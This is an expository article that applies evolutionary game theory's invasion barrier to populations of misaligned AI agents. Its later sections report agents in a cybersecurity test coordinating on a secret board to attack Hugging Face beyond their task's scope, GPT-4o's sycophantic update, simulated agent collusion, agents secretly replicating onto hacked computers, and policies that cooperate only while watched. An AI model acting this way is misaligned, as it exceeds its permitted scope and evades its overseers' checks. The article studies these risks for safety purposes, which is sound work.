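# Invasion barriers as a measure of how many misaligned agents a cooperating AI population can tolerate

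## What is an evolutionarily stable strategy, and what is its invasion barrier?

Evolutionary game theory is the study of large populations whose members repeatedly play a game with one another, and in which behaviour with higher payoffs becomes more common. Biologists developed it in the 1970s to explain why animals so seldom use their most dangerous weapons on members of their own species, and social scientists later used it to study how habits and norms spread. Its central concept is the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), which is a strategy that, once common, gets a higher payoff than any single rare alternative. The invasion barrier for a given alternative is the share of the population below which that alternative gets a lower payoff than the established strategy.

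In a large group of AI agents where most cooperate and a few are misaligned, meaning that they behave in ways their designers or users don't intend, the invasion barrier seems to measure how many misaligned agents the group can tolerate. Whether it is a good measure of this depends on the many assumptions in its definition.

### A population, a game and a deviant

Take a population so large that one agent more or less makes no difference. Chance pairs the agents off, each pair plays a game once, and chance then pairs them afresh. Almost all of them play the same strategy, the resident strategy, so call them residents. A small share *s* of the population plays something else. These are the deviants, or "mutants" in the biological literature. What an agent earns from an encounter is its payoff, which depends on the two strategies in the encounter and not on who plays them. Four numbers are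 then enough to describe a contest between a resident strategy and one deviant strategy:

| | against a resident | against a deviant |
|---|---|---|
| **a resident earns** | *a* | *b* |
| **a deviant earns** | *c* | *d* |

In the stag hunt, for example, two hunters each choose to hunt stag or hare. If both hunt stag, they catch one and each gets 4. A hunter who hunts stag alone gets 0, and one who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does. The philosopher Brian Skyrms uses these payoffs in *Evolution*, a chapter of his book *Signals*. If the residents are cooperators who hunt stag and the deviants hunt hare, then *a* = 4, *b* = 0, *c* = 3 and *d* = 3.

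### The two conditions

John Maynard Smith and George Price published the first definition of an ESS in *Nature* in 1973, in "The Logic of Animal Conflict". The idea was largely Price's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evolutionary Game Theory* quote Maynard Smith giving Price the credit a year earlier, with the remark that "Dr Price is better at having ideas than at publishing them". In the letters of the table, the resident strategy is an ESS if, against every possible deviant strategy, either

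- *a* > *c*, or
- *a* = *c* and *b* > *d*.

While deviants are rare, nearly every encounter is with a resident, so residents do better than deviants if *a* is greater than *c* and worse if it is smaller. The few encounters with deviants matter only if *a* and *c* are equal. In that case, the resident strategy is stable only if residents do better against deviants than deviants do against each other.

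Some strategies are stable only because of the tie-break. Blanc and Hansen (2022), in *Computational Complexity of Multi-Player Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, work through a small example, a version of the hawk-dove game. Two hawks fight and get −1 each, a hawk who meets a dove gets 2 and the dove gets nothing, and two doves get 1 each. Suppose the residents play a mixed strategy, one that leaves the choice to chance, by tossing a fair coin before each encounter to decide between hawk and dove. Any deviant then earns an average of ½ against them, which is also what they earn against one another. So *a* = *c* for every deviant, and encounters with residents give neither side an advantage. But against a deviant who plays hawk with probability *p*, a resident earns 2(*p* − ½)² more than another such deviant would, which is positive unless *p* = ½. The coin-tossers are therefore stable, though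 their advantage is small when deviants are few. If 1% of the population always plays hawk, the advantage is 0.005 per encounter. Skyrms notes that deviants held off only by the tie-break disappear more slowly than others.

If both comparisons tie, so that *a* = *c* and *b* = *d*, neither strategy has an advantage at any population share. A strategy is neutrally stable if no rare deviant can beat it, though some may do equally well. It differs from an ESS in that payoffs do not drive out an equally successful deviant, whose numbers can rise or fall by chance.

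In the stag hunt, a cooperator earns 4 against cooperators and a hare hunter earns 3 against them, so cooperation is an ESS. Hare hunting is also an ESS, because against hare hunters a hare hunter earns 3 and a cooperator earns 0. Maynard Smith (1974) noted in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* that a game may have several such strategies, and that the one a population settles on then depends on where it started. An ESS is sure to resist some small share of deviants, but that share could be a third or a millionth, so knowing that cooperation is an ESS gives little idea of how secure it is.

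### Deriving the barrier

Equivalently, the resident strategy is an ESS if, for every deviant strategy, there is some positive share of deviants below which residents earn more than deviants. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, stated stability in this form, with a small deviant share explicitly in the payoffs. The invasion barrier against a given deviant strategy is the largest threshold share that satisfies this definition.

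To find it, write down what each side expects to earn. An agent meets a resident with probability 1 − *s* and a deviant with probability *s*, so

- a resident expects (1 − *s*)*a* + *sb*,
- a deviant expects (1 − *s*)*c* + *sd*.

Subtracting the deviant's payoff from the resident's gives the residents' lead:

lead = (1 − *s*)(*a* − *c*) − *s*(*d* − *b*)

The term *a* − *c* is how much less a deviant earns than a resident when each meets a resident, and *d* − *b* is how much more a deviant earns than a resident when each meets a deviant. As *s* grows, the lead changes linearly from *a* − *c* to *b* − *d*. It is positive for small enough *s* above zero exactly when it starts above zero, or starts at zero and rises. These are the two conditions of Maynard Smith and Price, so the definitions agree.

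Suppose *a* > *c* and *d* > *b*. The lead starts positive, ends negative and crosses zero once, at

barrier = (*a* − *c*) / ((*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *b*))

If *a* > *c* and *d* ≤ *b*, the residents' lead stays positive for every share of deviants short of the whole population, so the barrier is 1, or 100%. The barrier is also 1 for a strategy that passes on the tie-break. If *a* < *c*, residents earn less than deviants as soon as the first one appears, so there is no barrier.

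For the stag hunt, *a* − *c* = 1 and *d* − *b* = 3, so the barrier is 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. A hare hunter always gets 3, while a cooperator expects 3.6 with 10% deviants, 3 with 25%, and 2.4 with 40%. Cooperators lose nearly all the benefit of hunting together before deviants reach the barrier. With 24% deviants, they expect only 3.04, although their strategy is still formally safe from invasion.

The barrier depends only on the ratio of the two gaps. Doubling every payoff leaves it at 25%, and so does adding the same bonus to the payoff of every agent that meets a cooperator, whether or not that agent cooperates. Changing the stag's value can change the barrier a good deal. *Evolutionary Stable Strategies in Games with Fuzzy Payoffs* (Situ, 2018) gives the general formula for the barrier protecting stag hunting as 1 − *h*/*g*, where *g* is each hunter's payoff from a shared stag and *h* is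 the payoff from hares. Cooperation is an ESS in all of these games, but with hares at 3, the barrier is 75% if the stag is worth 12 to each hunter and about 3% if it is worth 3.1.

Hare hunting has a barrier of *h*/*g*, or 75% with the original payoffs. The two barriers add up to 100% because they are the same crossing point measured from opposite ends. Situ treats a low barrier as a sign of a vulnerable population and grades each strategy by its smallest barrier against any alternative. This comes close to using the barrier as a measure of tolerance, but Situ justifies it by definition and tests it on payoff tables, not on any actual population.

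### Cooperation without a barrier

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of cooperation that fails the test. In Skyrms's version, two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 2 each, and when a cooperator meets a defector the cooperator earns 1 and the defector 4. With cooperators as residents and a share *s* of defectors,

- a cooperator expects 3(1 − *s*) + *s* = 3 − 2*s*,
- a defector expects 4(1 − *s*) + 2*s* = 4 − 2*s*.

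A defector's payoff is 1 higher than a cooperator's at every share of defectors. Cooperation therefore can't resist even the smallest group of defectors, although everyone would be better off if everyone cooperated.

The barrier formula applies only when *a* > *c*. Using it with these payoffs means dividing by zero. Other prisoner's dilemmas can be worse because the formula returns a number. For example, if two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a cooperator who meets a defector gets 0 while the defector gets 5, then *a* < *c*, but the formula still gives 2, a barrier of 200%.

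When cooperators invade a population of defectors, defection has a barrier of 100%. Defectors earn more than cooperators in any mixture of the two, so cooperators have no advantage at any share below 100%. These results assume that agents are paired at random and play the game once. Skyrms points out that Maynard Smith and Price's test is wrong when agents tend to meet their own kind. If the same two agents play repeatedly, other strategies become possible, including ones that answer defection with defection.

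### From payoffs to movement

Nothing so far has moved. The barrier compares payoffs at a given share of deviants, and to learn what the share does next one needs a rule connecting payoffs with growth. Taylor and Jonker supplied the usual one, now known as the replicator dynamics. They had two mechanisms in mind: agents may switch to strategies that are doing well, or successful agents may leave more offspring who behave as their parents did. Either way, a strategy's share grows when it earns more than the population average and shrinks when it earns less:

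rate of change of *s* = *s* × (deviants' payoff − average payoff)

When there are only two strategies, the average is a weighted mean of two payoffs, and the rule simplifies to

rate of change of *s* = *s*(1 − *s*) × (deviants' payoff − residents' payoff)

The last factor is the residents' lead with its sign reversed. The deviant share therefore falls when it is below the barrier, where residents are ahead, and rises when it is above. In the stag hunt the right-hand side is *s*(1 − *s*)(4*s* − 1), which is zero when deviants make up none, 25% or all of the population. The two ends attract the population and the middle point repels it. Skyrms calls the middle point a "knife-edge" because any movement off it carries the population all the way to one end.

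*Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review by Szabó and Fáth, defines a state's basin of attraction as the region from which a population returns to that state. In the stag hunt, the basin of the all-cooperator state consists of every mixture with fewer than 25% deviants, so the invasion barrier is 25%.

Running the rule in separate rounds shows how quickly the population changes. In each round, a strategy's share is multiplied by its payoff and divided by the average payoff. If the stag hunt starts with 20% hare hunters, cooperators earn 3.2 and the average is 3.16. The hare hunters shrink to 19.0%, then 17.8%, and fall below 1% after eighteen rounds. If they start at 30%, they grow to 31.5%, then 33.4%, becoming a majority after six rounds and exceeding 99% after ten. Recovery and collapse both begin slowly near the barrier, so the first few rounds are a poor guide to the outcome.

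The replicator rule determines this timetable but not the 25% threshold. Any rule that always shifts share towards the strategy with the higher payoff will push the population away from the same point in the same directions, provided that the payoffs in the table are the ones that drive the change. Maynard Smith thought this condition was met almost automatically in biology, because food, injury and delay all affect reproductive success. It is not met automatically when strategies spread by imitation. According to Skyrms, the payoff must then be whatever makes agents copy one another, and someone has to find out what that is in each application. For example, a payoff table that records how useful agents are to their owners would yield a barrier, but that barrier would predict nothing if the owners chose their agents by price.

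With three or more strategies, the static definition and the dynamics correspond less closely. Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund (1979), in *A Note on Evolutionary Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, proved that a population close enough to an ESS still always returns to it under the replicator dynamics. Their proof uses a third equivalent definition of an ESS, which is that the resident strategy earns more against any slightly disturbed population than that population earns, on average, against itself. When the resident strategy is a single action, such as hunting stag, residents therefore earn more than the population average after any small disturbance, so their share grows back.

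A stable mixture of strategies need not be an ESS, as Taylor and Jonker showed with a three-strategy game. In their game, the population returns to the mixture even after a disturbance by a certain group of deviants whose average payoff is higher than the residents'. This happens because the group contains two types with unequal payoffs, and its make-up changes as the type with the higher payoff outgrows the other. For games with two strategies, they found that the two kinds of stability are equivalent. In that setting, a single percentage can mark the edge of the basin. With more strategies, the edge is a curve or a surface, and how large a disturbance the population survives depends on the mix of strategies among the deviants.

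### One barrier against every deviant

The definition of an ESS gives each deviant strategy its own barrier. Even the stag hunt has infinitely many possible deviant strategies, since an agent could hunt hare half the time, 51% of the time, or in any other proportion. The barriers could all be positive and still get arbitrarily close to zero, with 10% against one deviant, 1% against the next, 0.1% against another, and so on. For a population of any size, there would then be some deviant strategy for which even one agent was too many. A uniform invasion barrier rules this out because it is a single positive share that works as a barrier against every possible deviant strategy.

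In the stag hunt, suppose a deviant hunts hare with probability *q* and stag otherwise. It earns 4 − *q* against a cooperator, so *a* − *c* = *q*, and *d* − *b* works out to *q*(4*q* − 1). Substituting both into the formula gives a barrier of 1/(4*q*) when *q* is above a quarter, and 100% otherwise. A deviant who hunts hare half the time therefore faces a barrier of 50%. The barrier is lowest at *q* = 1, where the deviant always hunts hare, and equals the 25% already found. So 25% is the largest uniform barrier in this game. Cooperators resist invasion as long as the population's overall rate of hare hunting, *s* times *q*, stays under a quarter, however the deviants spread it over their encounters.

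In any game with finitely many actions that agents play in pairs, every ESS has a uniform invasion barrier, a result that Blanc and Hansen trace to the 1979 note by Hofbauer and colleagues. One proof uses the same dilution. Any deviant strategy is a blend of the resident strategy and a deviant that leaves out at least one action the residents use. Blending in more of the resident strategy never lowers the barrier, so only the deviants that leave out such an action need checking. They form a closed and bounded set, and the barrier is positive and changes continuously across it, so it has a smallest value above zero, which is a uniform barrier.

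The theorem guarantees that the barrier is positive, but the barrier can be small. In the stag hunt with a stag worth 3.1, it is about 3%. The theorem also doesn't help much in finding the barrier when agents have many actions to choose from. Blanc and Hansen report that even deciding whether a given strategy is an ESS of a two-player game is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. The theorem is also restricted to interactions between pairs. Blanc and Hansen cite Igal Milchtaich's example of a four-player game in which an ESS has a positive barrier against each deviant but no uniform barrier that holds against all of them.

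Even when an invasion barrier holds against every possible deviant strategy, it applies only to populations with one resident strategy and one deviant strategy. *Evolutionary Stability Against Multiple Mutations* (Ghatak, Rao and Shaiju, 2012) gives a two-action game in which an ESS has an advantage over each of two deviant strategies alone, but loses this advantage when both arrive together in equal numbers, however small.

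## What would the barrier say about misaligned AI agents?

To apply the barrier to AI, we need a counterpart for each term of the game. The population is the set of deployed agents that deal with one another, such as all the buying and selling agents on an online marketplace. A strategy is an agent's policy, the rule that determines what it does in each situation, whether that rule comes from training or instructions. The resident strategy is the cooperative policy of nearly all the agents, and the misaligned agents are the deviants. If the marketplace had 10,000 agents and the payoffs of the stag hunt, a barrier of 25% would mean that cooperation earns a higher payoff than the misaligned policy as long as fewer than 2,500 agents are misaligned.

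Payoff is harder to apply to AI agents, because it has to mean whatever makes a policy spread, which may not be what the agents earn. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, compare the choices of developers, consumers and regulators to natural selection, because those choices affect which models people use, copy or ban.

### How a policy spreads

Users may switch to whichever AI assistant earns them more. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users, each with an assistant that was based on one of three language models and instructed to be either selfish or public-spirited. The assistants played games in which cooperation benefits the group but each player can gain by not cooperating. Each user then compared results with a random peer, and was more likely to copy the peer's model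 and instructions the more the peer had earned. With groups of 64, between 81% and 91% of users ended up with selfish assistants, depending on the game. Real users would probably switch more slowly, because the simulated ones had no brand loyalty and could switch without expense or effort. A selfish assistant also isn't misaligned in the usual sense, since it does what its user asked, even though it is a deviant from the group's point of view.

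Agents can also copy one another directly. In *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), groups of eight language-model agents repeatedly chose whether to collude. Colluders typically gained 20% if enough agents joined in and lost 20% if too few did, while agents that stayed out kept what they had. All the agents saw the results of each round before choosing again. When two or four colluders were enough to succeed, collusion became more common, even among agents whose training had discouraged it. When six or eight were needed, early failures deterred the agents, and collusion often fell almost to zero. A barrier would produce this pattern. The game is a stag hunt with the roles reversed, because collusion is the risky joint venture and good behaviour is the safe option.

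Something similar has happened outside a game, during an OpenAI cybersecurity test. About 1,200 agents found one another on a secret message board, and roughly 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). The economist Sylvain Chassang quotes some of the agents' reasoning in *Interactive Alignment* (2026). One agent noted that the attack was outside the task's intended scope, but carried on because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Another called the others' actions unethical and refused.

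The remaining channel is retraining, in which a developer changes a model so that highly rated behaviour becomes more frequent. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, after adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) suggests that this happened because the changes in the update had together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery, and because user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. Flattery could therefore become more common through good ratings, without earning anyone money.

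So each channel has its own payoff, and a barrier for AI agents means little unless we specify the channel. A flattering assistant might lose money for its users and still get better ratings than an honest one. Honesty could then have a high barrier where users switch assistants based on earnings, and no barrier where developers retrain on ratings.

### Three meanings of tolerance

People who ask how many misaligned agents a population can tolerate may have any of three questions in mind:

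- Will the deviants spread?
- Will the other agents switch to different behaviour?
- How much damage will the deviants do?

In the simplest reading of the replicator dynamics, deviants gain share only when other agents adopt their strategy. Misaligned AI agents could also spread without converting anyone. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models a group that grows by breaking into computers and secretly starting more agents there. Larger groups are better at breaking in, so the model has a critical size below which the group shrinks and above which it grows rapidly. Unlike an invasion barrier, which is a share of the population, this threshold is a number of agents.

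Other agents can also change their behaviour while the deviants' share stays the same. Many of the public-spirited strategies that Willis and colleagues collected cooperate only while enough others do. In a public goods game, the group's total payoff collapsed for two of the three models in groups where the public-spirited share was only around 40%. The mix of strategies in each group was fixed, so no user had switched to a selfish assistant. The public-spirited programs had probably stopped cooperating. Committed agents, which keep their behaviour whatever it earns, may also get others to switch by persistence alone, even if they don't do well themselves.

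We can use the barrier to answer the question about spread, but not the one about damage. It also applies to switching if agents switch to pursue the payoffs in the table.

### Damage below the barrier

In the stag hunt, a population with 20% deviants is still below the invasion barrier, but cooperators earn 3.2 instead of 4, a loss of 20%. Someone who could accept a loss of only 10% would have to limit deviants to 10% of the population, well under half the barrier.

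The losses also add up during the recovery. Over the eighteen rounds it takes for the deviants to fall below 1%, the average agent earns about 7.4 less than it would have if everyone had cooperated, which is nearly two full rounds of payoff. That might be only a nuisance if each round lasted a day, but few people would say that the population had tolerated the deviants if each round lasted a year.

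The barrier accounts only for harm to the agents themselves. Suppose that each hare hunter also leaked its customers' data. The customers aren't players in the game, so their losses don't appear in the payoff table, and the barrier stays at 25% no matter how bad the leak is.

Damage can also be small when there is no barrier. In the public goods game used by Willis and colleagues, each contribution doubles in value and the whole group shares it equally. In a group of 64, a contributor gets back only about 3% of what it puts in, so free-riding always gives a higher payoff in a single round, and agents that contribute unconditionally have no barrier. But one free-rider lowers everyone else's payoff only from 2 to 1.97. The lack of a barrier matters mainly when other agents can copy the free-rider.

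In another of their games, the group avoids a disaster if at least half its members contribute, and any further contributions are wasted. The total payoff is therefore highest when exactly half contribute. If more than half are contributing, replacing some of the surplus contributors with free-riders raises the group's total payoff. Damage has to be measured separately, as a curve plotted against the share of deviants, and Willis and colleagues draw such curves separately from their simulation of imitation. For one model, even groups of 64 with only public-spirited strategies and no deviants achieved just half of the possible welfare in a game about a shared resource.

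### When the goal and the payoff differ

A misaligned agent's goal may have no bearing on how well its policy spreads. An agent that secretly steers purchases towards one supplier will gain users if it is fast and cheap, and lose them if it is slow. Its goal affects its chances of invading only if pursuing that goal changes its speed or price. Payoffs would therefore not select against a dangerous goal that does not reduce performance, but they might eliminate a harmless quirk within weeks if it annoys users.

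Helping humans can put an AI agent at a competitive disadvantage. Chassang studies a population of AI farmers who trade with one another to make beer. Each farmer can give some of its beer to humans, and it invests the rest in taking over more farms. Policies spread through that investment, so the more beer a policy gives away, the more slowly it spreads. If farmers trade with anyone, selfish farmers who give nothing outgrow the generous ones from the start, so generosity has no invasion barrier.

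It gets one if generous farmers refuse to trade with anybody who doesn't follow their whole set of rules, including the rule about refusing. Let *k* be the share of beer that they give to humans. A generous farmer keeps 1 − *k* after trading with its own kind and makes nothing when it meets a selfish farmer. A selfish farmer makes nothing from the generous ones and keeps 1 after trading with another selfish farmer. In the notation of the payoff table, *a* = 1 − *k*, *b* = *c* = 0 and *d* = 1, so

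barrier = (1 − *k*) / (2 − *k*)

In this model, the more the agents do for humans, the fewer deviants they can withstand. If the farmers give away 10% of their beer, the barrier is 47%. It falls to 33% if they give away half, and to 9% if they give away 90%.

Chassang also ran the game with a language model making the decisions for 100 farms over 100 rounds. The farms began with written principles that required them to return at least half their beer. Those with the strict trading rules returned 27% over the whole run, compared with 14% for those that traded with anyone. By the last twenty rounds, both were down to about 6%. Returns fell this far despite the theoretical barrier of a third, probably in part because deviants kept arriving. In every round, each farm had a 25% chance that the model would rewrite one of its principles from scratch, and all farms also revised their principles.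 Chassang chose high rates of change to keep the simulations cheap, so the speed of the decline is weak evidence about real deployments.

The formula for the barrier appears in one of Chassang's proofs, as a step in showing that the strict farmers can recover from a small invasion. Chassang calls a population's alignment evolutionarily stable if the population can recover from a small invasion by any single type of deviant and humans get at least some of the output. Any positive barrier is enough for the population to recover, and Chassang doesn't offer the barrier's size as a measure of tolerance.

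Nobody else appears to have done so for AI agents either, though some have measured related things. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports how often aggressive strategies written by language models take over when they start as two-thirds of the population. Without noise, they took over in fewer than two-thirds of runs for each of the twelve combinations of model and prompt. This measures resistance from one starting mix, not the share of aggressive strategies at which resistance fails. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability that two randomly chosen agents have incompatible goals. In a large population with two incompatible goals, this probability is 37.5% whether a quarter or three-quarters of the agents are misaligned, so it can't distinguish a mostly aligned population from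 a mostly misaligned one. Using the invasion barrier to measure tolerance for misaligned AI agents is therefore a proposal assembled from existing theory, with no record of successful use.

### Many copies of one model

In evolutionary theory, deviants usually arrive rarely and independently, because a mutation in one animal doesn't cause the same mutation in others. But a faulty update to an AI model changes every copy that receives it, and all those agents may become deviants within days. The number to compare with the barrier is then the model's share of the population. If the barrier is 25% and one model runs 40% of the agents, a single faulty update can push the population over the barrier, even if no agent was misaligned the day before.

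Hammond and colleagues expect many AI agents to run on a small number of similar models, since only well-resourced developers can build the most advanced ones. Agents built on the same model share its biases, security holes and ways of failing. Hammond and colleagues recommend using a variety of models, watching for correlated behaviour and releasing updates gradually.

Using a variety of models could make crossing the barrier much less likely. Suppose there are 1,000 agents, the barrier is 25%, and each agent has a 1% chance each month of becoming a deviant through a faulty update. If the agents fail independently, about ten will be deviants after a month, and the chance of reaching 250 is practically zero. If they are all copies of one model and fail together, the expected number is still ten, but there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 become deviants. With five equally common models that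 fail independently of each other, two have to fail in the same month to cross the barrier, which has a chance of about 1 in 1,000. With ten models, three have to fail, and the chance is about 1 in 9,000.

These figures are optimistic, because different models may not fail independently. Hammond and colleagues point out that developers train their models on largely overlapping data, and sometimes on text written by other models, so ten brands of agent could have far fewer than ten independent ways of going wrong. Even if only one of five models failed, which would stay below the barrier, the remaining cooperators would lose a fifth of their payoff in the stag hunt.

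The GPT-4o update shows how fast such a change can happen. OpenAI began releasing it on a Thursday and finished on the Friday, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company had first tried the update on a small group of users, a gradual release that should limit the number of deviants. But those users seemed to like the new version, and the standard tests generally looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway. A trial on 1% of users keeps the deviant share at 1% only if someone measures the harm during the trial and halts the rollout. This trial measured approval, which had probably helped flattery to spread.

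Shared models also have an advantage, because a developer can correct all the copies at once. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on the Monday, which took about a day. The invasion barrier doesn't account for this kind of intervention. In the theory, a population that has crossed the barrier keeps moving towards the deviant strategy, but OpenAI reversed a change that users had seemed to like. How many misaligned agents such a population can absorb may depend less on its barrier than on how soon somebody notices the problem and whether they can still undo the update.

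### Deviants that behave like residents

A misaligned agent may also cooperate as long as conditions stay the same. For example, it might hunt stag like everyone else until nobody is checking, and then hunt hare. Before that moment it earns 4 against any other agent, as the residents do. Cooperation is therefore at most neutrally stable against it, and the number of these agents can grow by chance or because the company that sells them markets them well. If they make up 30% of the population when the checks stop, the share of agents hunting hare immediately exceeds the 25% barrier, even though no one had seen any agent hunt hare before.

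The strategies that Willis and colleagues collected include a mild version of this. In the public goods game, selfish strategies written by Google's Gemini cooperated far more than the other models' selfish strategies in every round except the last, when they were slightly more likely to defect. Someone who watched only the early rounds could mistake many of them for cooperators. Even groups made up only of these strategies did fairly well, because the last of the twenty rounds counted no more than any other. If most of the value had been at stake in the final round, the same strategies could have done much more damage.

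A policy that cooperates until certain conditions arise is more dangerous when many agents are copies of one model, because the copies are likely to respond to the same conditions and stop cooperating at the same time. Anyone who estimates a barrier from recorded matches between agents will miss such a policy unless some of the matches include the conditions that trigger it.

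## What if several kinds of misaligned agents are present at once?

Different agents can be misaligned in different ways at the same time. On a marketplace, some might pad their invoices while others approve payments without reading them. An ESS only has to withstand one kind of misaligned agent at a time. Weibull notes in *What Have We Learned from Evolutionary Game Theory So Far?* (1998) that this assumes deviants appear so rarely that the population has time to recover from one kind before the next arrives. We have little reason to expect such pauses when many developers are updating many models.

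A uniform barrier helps somewhat. Suppose two kinds of deviant together make up a smaller share of the population than the uniform barrier. On average, they earn the same as a single deviant strategy that chooses between the two kinds at random. Residents earn more than that strategy, so at least one of the two kinds must do worse than the residents, though the other could still do better.

In the stag hunt, only the population's overall rate of hare hunting matters, so the 25% barrier holds against every mixture of deviants. In other games, mixtures can do more damage.

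### Two deviants that balance each other

Ghatak and colleagues show the problem with a two-action game in which both agents get −1 if they choose the same action and 0 if they choose different ones. For example, the agents could be two programs that slow each other down when they use the same server. The only ESS is to pick one of the two servers by tossing a fair coin, which earns −½ on average against any opponent.

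If a small share *s* of deviants who use A only a quarter of the time joins the population, B becomes slightly busier than A. The deviants use B more than the residents do, so they earn *s*/8 less. But if an equal number of deviants who use A three-quarters of the time also join, the servers are equally busy and everyone earns −½, however small the two groups are.

If the groups are unequal, the rarer kind earns more than the residents. With 1% of agents favouring B and 2% favouring A, server A is busier, so the agents that favour B earn −0.49875, while the residents earn −0.5. Under the replicator dynamics, the rarer kind grows and the more common kind shrinks until each makes up about 1.4% of the population, and both then stay at that level.

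Yet the servers end up equally busy again. *Evolutionary Game Theory* (Cressman and Apaloo, 2016) describes this property, strong stability, in which the population's average behaviour returns to the ESS after a small disturbance, even if a different mix of agents now produces it. It also gives a version of rock-paper-scissors in which an ESS is not stable if the population changes in separate rounds instead of continuously, which may matter for AI models that developers update in batches. Although the average returns to normal, the deviants remain, along with any harm they do that the payoffs don't include.

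### Stability against many deviants

Ghatak and colleagues propose a stricter definition of stability. A resident strategy is stable against *m* deviants if, for any *m* deviant strategies, there is a positive threshold such that residents earn more than every deviant as long as no deviant's share exceeds the threshold. When *m* = 1, this is the ordinary definition of an ESS.

To see what the definition demands, write *s*ⱼ for the share of deviant *j* and *S* for the total share of deviants. The residents' lead over deviant *i* is

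(1 − *S*) × (how much better a resident does than *i* against residents) + the sum over all deviants *j* of *s*ⱼ × (how much better a resident does than *i* against *j*)

If deviant *i* does worse than a resident against residents, the first term is positive and outweighs the rest when deviants are rare. If it does equally well, the first term is zero and the comparison depends only on encounters with deviants. The resident must then do better than *i* against *i* itself, and at least as well as *i* against every other strategy. If *i* did better than the resident against even one other strategy, *i* would come out ahead whenever agents playing that strategy sufficiently outnumbered those playing *i*, no matter how small both groups were.

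Ghatak and colleagues prove that this test is exact for two deviants. It is also exact for any larger number, because each additional deviant adds another term of the same kind to the sum, and the test already ensures that this term isn't negative. So a strategy that is stable against every pair of deviants is also stable against any larger group.

They also prove that such a strategy must be pure, meaning that it always uses the same action. If the residents choose at random between several actions, their payoff is a weighted average of what those actions earn. Now suppose that each of these actions is also played all the time by a few deviants. An average can't be higher than every number in it, so at least one kind of deviant does at least as well as the residents. The coin-tossers in the server game and the hawk-dove game fail for this reason. *Systemic-risk and evolutionary stable strategies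 in a financial network* (2022) applies the result to a model of a financial network whose agents choose between two strategies. Depending on the network, the model settles on one strategy or on a mixture, and only the pure outcomes are stable against several deviants at once.

A strategy that passes the stricter test also has a uniform barrier. Let *e* be the threshold when each rival action, meaning any action the residents don't play, is played by a separate deviant. Any other deviant mixes these actions, possibly with the resident action. If deviants make up at most *e* of the population in total, no rival action can account for more than *e* of the population's behaviour. Each rival action then earns less than the resident action, and so does any mix that includes a rival action.

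Ghatak and colleagues state the barrier as *e*/*m* for each of *m* kinds of deviant. If *e* is 12%, the barrier is 6% each for two kinds and 1% each for twelve. The total stays at 12% however many kinds there are, so someone monitoring the population can count all the deviants together without sorting them by type.

### Deviants that help each other

In games with two actions, a pure strategy passes the stricter test whenever it is an ESS. With three actions, deviants can complement each other. Let Y be an agent that sends inflated invoices and Z an agent that approves any invoice for a share of the money. Honest residents refuse to deal with either, and the payoffs are as follows:

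| | against a resident | against Y | against Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a resident earns** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Y earns** | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| **Z earns** | 0 | 10 | 0 |

If only one of Y and Z is present among the residents, it earns 0 at any share of the population while residents earn 1, so the barrier against each is 100%. When both are present, Y earns ten times Z's share and Z earns ten times Y's share. Once Z makes up more than 10% of the population, a single Y earns more than a resident. If Y and Z are equally common, both earn more than residents when their total share is above 20%.

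Suppose Y and Z each make up 11% of the population. If the replicator rule runs in rounds, as in the earlier stag hunt calculation, residents are a minority after five rounds and below 1% after eight. Anyone who had tested Y and Z separately would have concluded that the population could tolerate any number of either.

A search among single deviants would have found the danger if it had included agents that switch at random between Y and Z, which the ESS definition also covers. An agent that tosses a fair coin between them earns 5 on average against its own kind, which gives a barrier of 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. No other deviant has a lower barrier, so 20% is the uniform barrier. It also protects the population against separate groups of Y and Z, because when they total less than 20% of the population, they earn less on average than the residents and their combined share shrinks.

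But one of the two can still earn more than the residents for a while. With 12% Z and 1% Y, the total is only 13%, but Y earns 1.2. The total has to stay below 10% for both to earn less than the residents in every mix. The same population therefore has a barrier of 100%, 20% or 10%, depending on whether the test covers each deviant alone, every blend of them, or every deviant's payoff in every mix.

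Whether the 10% matters depends on how long the advantage lasts. In this example, Z earns only 0.1, so Y and Z each fall to about 1.3% of the population after one round and less than 0.2% after two. *Evolutionarily Stable Preferences Against Multiple Mutations in Multi-player Games* (Tu and Juang, 2018) would count this as a failed invasion, since a deviant that gains at the expense of other deviants loses its advantage once they die out. The stricter figure matters if something else keeps Z above 10%, such as a fault in a popular model that nobody fixes.

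The 10% barrier disappears if Y earns 1 against residents instead of 0. Honest behaviour is still an ESS, because residents do better against Y than Y does against itself. But Y now does better than residents whenever there is more than one Z for every nine Ys, however rare both are. This game therefore has a pure ESS that fails Ghatak and colleagues' test. They suspected that some games with three or more actions have such an ESS, but had neither a proof nor an example. Even so, Z still earns almost nothing when Y is rare, and the replicator dynamics still return the population to the ESS after a small enough invasion.

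### Coalitions in larger groups

Many transactions involve more than two agents, such as a buyer, a seller and a payment processor. Tu and Juang study games of this kind in which agents can see one another's preferences and adapt to them. They find that in two-player games, an equilibrium withstands any number of deviant types if it is efficient enough and every player would lose by deviating alone. With more players, these conditions no longer guarantee this, because several players can deviate together without being worse off.

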